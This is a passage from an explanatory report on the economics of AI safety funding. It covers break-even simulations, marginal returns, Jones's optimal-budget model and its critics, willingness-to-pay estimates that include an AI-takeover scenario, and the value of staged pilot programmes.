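The simulation treated the inputs as unrelated. The next table uses the same values and weights but links two inputs, so that a high value of one always comes with a high value of the other, or always with a low one.

| Relationship | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| All inputs independent | $43 billion |
| High r with high a | $43 billion |
| High p with high r | $80 billion |
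| High p with low r | $12 billion |
| High p with low L | $5 billion |

When r and a succeed or fail together, the average doesn't change, because the break-even condition adds the two benefits. The chance of at least breaking even falls from 60% to 58%, and the chance that total benefits come to less than $1 billion rises from 7% to 9%. This matters little for a government with many other programmes, but it would matter more for a foundation putting most of its money into one line of research.

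Relationships among p, r and L matter far more, because the condition multiplies them. The fourth row covers the case where advanced AI is very hard to control, so the risk is high and research achieves little. The last row is at least as plausible, since the largest catastrophes should be the least likely. That assumption cuts the average by nearly nine-tenths, because the simulation had assigned a 25% probability to a baseline risk of 30% even for a $10 trillion disaster. Wider adoption could also raise p, which would link a to the risk as well.

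### A checklist for reading a break-even study

- Make sure that p and L describe the same event, over the same period.
- Look for the break-even value of every input, and for a reason to think the true value is on the right side of it.
- Find out where r came from. A model that assumes productive research can't be evidence that research is productive.
- If there is a simulation, ask for the median and the chance of breaking even as well as the average, then ask what happens to the average without the top 1% of draws.
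- Ask which inputs the simulation treats as unrelated, starting with p and L.
- Work out how much of the risk would arrive before the research is usable.
- Check that the costs and benefits use the same discount rate, and which rule it comes from.
- Ask what companies and foundations would have done without the programme, and what they would do with money it saves them.
- Try a small negative value for r and for a. If the study rules these out, it should explain why.

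## From worth funding to how much to spend

A programme can be worth more than it costs and still be too large, because excellent results from the first few billion dollars can make up for poor results from the last few. To choose a budget, the analyst has to estimate what each increase would achieve.

### Average and marginal returns

Suppose the government could build up the $10 billion programme in three steps. The table shows the value of each step if L is $1 trillion, ignoring adoption. The risk reductions are illustrative (author's own arithmetic).

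| Part of the budget | Cost | Risk reduction | Value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | $2 billion | 0.7 points | $7 billion | $3.50 |
| Second part | $4 billion | 0.5 points | $5 billion | $1.25 |
| Last part | $4 billion | 0.2 points | $2 billion | $0.50 |
| Whole programme | $10 billion | 1.4 points | $14 billion | $1.40 |

The average return is $1.40 per dollar, so the programme passes a break-even test with a surplus of $4 billion. But the marginal return, the return on the last dollars spent, is only 50 cents per dollar. If the government spent only $6 billion, the surplus would rise to $6 billion. At the best budget, an extra dollar lowers the expected loss by one dollar.

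A programme can also fail the test when a smaller version would pass. If L were $700 billion, the whole programme would be worth $9.8 billion, just less than its cost, but the first $2 billion would still buy risk reduction worth $4.9 billion.

Returns usually fall as a budget grows because sensible funders start with the best projects. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give another reason: safety measures make one another less useful. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and a network that detects new pathogens early would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place,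 the other removes only 0.25. An analyst who tested the two separately and added the results would conclude that together they eliminate the risk, when a quarter of it would remain.

The return on each extra dollar can rise at first if research needs expensive equipment before it can produce anything. A programme with $2 billion, for example, can't afford a laboratory that costs $3 billion to build. The analyst then has to compare complete programmes of different sizes, because a rule of stopping at the first unprofitable dollar would prevent any spending at all.

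### Better uses for the same money

The second part of the programme returns $1.25 per dollar, which justifies funding it only if the money has no better use. Suppose the government has a fixed $10 billion and could also spend it on pandemic prevention at a constant return of $2 per dollar. It should put $2 billion into AI safety and $8 billion into pandemic prevention, for a total value of $23 billion. Spending everything on AI safety would give $14 billion (author's own arithmetic).

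Pandemic prevention is a serious rival to AI safety for funding because some of its benefits are easier to check. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics of this severity have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of about 1%, so prevention would have to remove about a fifth of that risk. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable, but that is a judgement, whereas the 1% is based on experience.

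### Jones's model of the best budget

Jones tries to calculate the best budget directly. The people in his model face a one-off risk of extinction at the end of a period, normally ten years, and choose what share of their income to spend each year on reducing that risk. In the main version, they care only about their own lives.

The calculation starts with how risk falls as spending rises. In the March 2025 draft, Jones uses an exponential curve, which is equivalent to:

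remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^k]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and k is total spending measured in years of GDP. The last input, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones starts with a δ₀ of 1% and sets both φ and ξ to one half. Spending a year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, but no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%.

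People should keep spending until:

value of a dollar of consumption today = fall in risk from one more dollar × value of future life

The left side rises with spending because people value each remaining dollar more as they give up consumption. Jones assumes that halving consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable. The right side falls because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, so the two sides meet.

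Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to estimate. If s is the share of income spent on safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = percentage fall in risk for each 1% rise in spending × remaining risk × value of life ÷ yearly consumption

At $10 million per statistical life and consumption of $56,000 a year, a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Suppose 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, and the remaining risk is 1%. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, which is Jones's rough lower estimate of the best share of GDP to spend.

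Solving the full model gives a much higher answer of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, slightly above the 15.3% in Klement's commentary. The table shows how Jones's answer changes when one input changes.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
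| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best budget is smaller if the spending is less effective, but it is also smaller if the spending is more effective, because it then takes less money to remove most of the removable risk. A large recommended budget therefore doesn't mean that the research is especially productive.

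Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk uniformly from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and ξ from 0% to 99%. He also varied the value of life and the length of the period. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% in 65.1%, and in between in the other 1.8%. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP. He has since told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. By comparison, the $10 billion programme would spend $1 billion a year.

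### When the best budget is zero

On Jones's curve, the first dollar removes more risk than any later one, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, none is. This is why so many of the runs give an optimal spend of exactly zero. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, this happens when the initial risk is below about 0.24% (author's own arithmetic). The 2022 superforecasters' estimate is well below that, at roughly 0.05% over ten years. Drawing the risk uniformly between 0% and 2% gives only a 2.5% chance of a value as low as theirs, so their estimate has little influence on Jones's averages.

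A break-even test can pass at the same low risk because it may assume that research is much more effective. On Jones's baseline curve, spending $10 billion, about one three-thousandth of a year's GDP, would remove about 0.012% of the risk. The extinction case for the $10 billion programme assumed 1%, nearly ninety times as much. With Jones's figure, the programme would need a baseline risk of about 2.6% to break even on the lives of living Americans, compared with 0.03% with the 1% assumption (author's own arithmetic).

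Nobody has measured either figure. Jones sets his curve by judging what spending a whole year's GDP could achieve, and the curve's shape then determines the effect of the first $10 billion. A new field may have inexpensive early discoveries that such a smooth curve would miss. If so, the first $10 billion could be an excellent investment even if spending 1% of GDP every year would be wasteful.

### What the discussants thought

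Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. His *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* praises Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data, but questions several parts of the model.

Jones compares AI with COVID-19. Americans accepted a loss of nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Lashkari replies that everyone could see what COVID did and what fighting it would cost, whereas both the AI catastrophe and the investment against it are much less clear. He also suspects that survey answers about the risk are overconfident and depend on how the question is worded.

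Jones takes the development of AI as given and chooses only the safety budget. Lashkari points out that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how it develops. He puts total AI investment at about 1% of American GDP, so Jones's baseline safety budget would be roughly sixteen times as large. Spending on that scale would very likely change how AI develops.

Lashkari also suggests that a government unsure of the probabilities might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible ones. This rule could support a larger budget if the worst case is a high baseline risk, or a smaller budget if the worst case is that the research achieves nothing.

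Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, "incontrovertible". But she observes that he does not say who would do the spending, and suggests that national governments could act for their own citizens. The result would then depend on how many governments took part. If Jones's curve describes spending by the whole world, a country with a quarter of world output that spent 15.8% of its GDP alone would remove 24% of the removable risk, compared with 67% if every country spent that share (author's own arithmetic).

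### What people would pay and what the money would buy

Jones's baseline budget does not pass an ordinary break-even test. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, the risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost (author's own arithmetic).

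The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the first dollar would return about 42 cents and the best baseline budget would be zero. With an initial risk of 5%, the best budget would be about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations use the same condition, and by this report's own rough arithmetic, only about a sixth of them would still give a best budget above zero. The claim that the best budget is usually at least 1% of GDP therefore seems to need a higher risk, or more effective research, than the draft assumes.

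The $33,000 is the most a person should be willing to pay for that reduction in risk, however it is achieved. The $134,000 is what the reduction would cost if research worked as Jones assumes. Knowing what people should be willing to pay doesn't establish that anyone can supply the reduction for less. For example, Jones and two co-authors had earlier estimated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid COVID deaths altogether, but nobody could provide that outcome.

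Growiec and Prettner estimate willingness to pay without modelling a research programme. They compare a future in which a powerful AI takes over but might destroy humanity with one in which it is certain to be safe. They calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to have the safe one. For their main results, they assume the economy grows 30% a year after the takeover, and they discount future welfare at 3% a year. People would give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

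The share is so large partly because growth is so fast. If the takeover instead brings a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, people would give up about 25% of their consumption. At 30% growth, that loss puts them only about one year behind where they would have been (author's own arithmetic). With slower growth and more impatient people, the share falls to about 12%, which is why Growiec and Prettner report at least 10% even for low risk estimates.

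Growiec and Prettner link the two 1% chances to Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, but the two chances add up to about 2% and apply only after a takeover. To match LeCun's estimate, they also assume a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over. Multiplying these by the 2% gives 0.01% (author's own arithmetic). Someone who shares LeCun's view would give up 10% of consumption only once AI had taken over, and should pay far less today.

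Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Their figures show that removing the risk would be extremely valuable. To recommend a budget, they would also need to know how much risk each dollar removes, which is the unknown that a break-even analyst solves for.

### Testing a whole package

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of proposed American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

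They deliberately use cautious values. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of it would go to Americans alive today, so the result does not depend on future generations.

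The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more likely. But the result depends on that judgement, since a reduction below 0.062 points would not cover the cost (author's arithmetic).

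The result for the whole package also doesn't establish that its AI component is worth funding. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they list. If that $10 billion achieved nothing, the package could still pass easily because of the pandemic measures. With the same cautious values, the AI work on its own would have to lower the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, to pass (this report's calculation).

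Their approach does offer a rule for when to stop spending, which is to fund every measure that passes a cost-benefit test. Because measures can make one another less effective, the government should test each one as if the better ones were already in place. International cooperation could justify more spending. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the test for the United States alone, but several countries could share the cost and all come out ahead.

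### Paying to find out whether research works

A government unsure about the research can fund a small first stage of the $10 billion programme and decide about the rest when the results arrive. The first stage can be worthwhile even when the full programme fails its break-even test.

Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and L is $1 trillion. The research has a 30% chance of removing a fifth of the risk, which would be worth $20 billion, and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. The full programme is worth $6 billion on average, $4 billion less than it costs.

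Now suppose that spending the first $1 billion would quickly show whether the research works, and that the government spends the other $9 billion only if it does. The average cost is $1 billion + 30% × $9 billion, or $3.7 billion, while the average benefit is still $6 billion. The staged programme therefore has an average net benefit of $2.3 billion. The first stage would be worth funding at any cost up to $3.3 billion (author's own arithmetic throughout this example).

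The gain comes from the chance to stop, so it disappears if the government would continue whatever the results. Officials who have hired staff and announced a ten-year plan may find reasons to continue after a bad result. They can make that harder by deciding in advance which results would end the programme.

A first stage can also give the wrong answer. If it identified both good and bad research correctly 80% of the time, the average gain would fall from $2.3 billion to $0.4 billion. If its accuracy were below about 76%, the government would do better not to start.

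Even an accurate result has no value if it could not change the decision. The earlier estimate of 2% for r assumed a 50% chance of finding a technique and a 50% chance that developers adopt it. Suppose a pilot could show whether each step would succeed. If both did, r would rise to 8%, worth $8 billion with L at $1 trillion. That would not justify spending another $9 billion, so the pilot would have no value. If L were $3 trillion, success would be worth $24 billion, and the pilot would be worth up to $3.75 billion.

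A pilot can't test a technique on models that don't exist yet, so it is harder to find out whether the technique will work on more capable models. In AI safety, funders may learn from a first stage whether the science works and whether companies will use it, but much of the uncertainty about r may remain.

Waiting for the result also reduces the benefit of the research, because later research has less risk left to reduce. The next table uses the original example, again with a constant yearly risk, and assumes that the research works as soon as the government funds the second stage.

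| Length of the first stage | Share of the risk still ahead | Average gain from staging |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate result | 100% | +$2.3 billion |
| 1 year | 90% | +$1.7 billion |
| 2 years | 79% | +$1.0 billion |
| 3 years | 69% | +$0.4 billion |
| 5 years | 49% | −$0.8 billion |

Staging stops being worthwhile once the first stage takes longer than about 3.7 years. The limit is shorter if more of the risk comes early. If half of the ten-year risk fell in the first two years, even a two-year pilot would lose $0.7 billion on average.

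Delay also loses more when the research is likely to succeed. If the chance of success were 70% instead of 30%, funding everything immediately would gain $4 billion on average. A two-year pilot followed by full funding would gain slightly less, about $3.8 billion, because the pilot would usually show that full funding should have started earlier. A one-year pilot would still be better than immediate funding, gaining about $5.2 billion.
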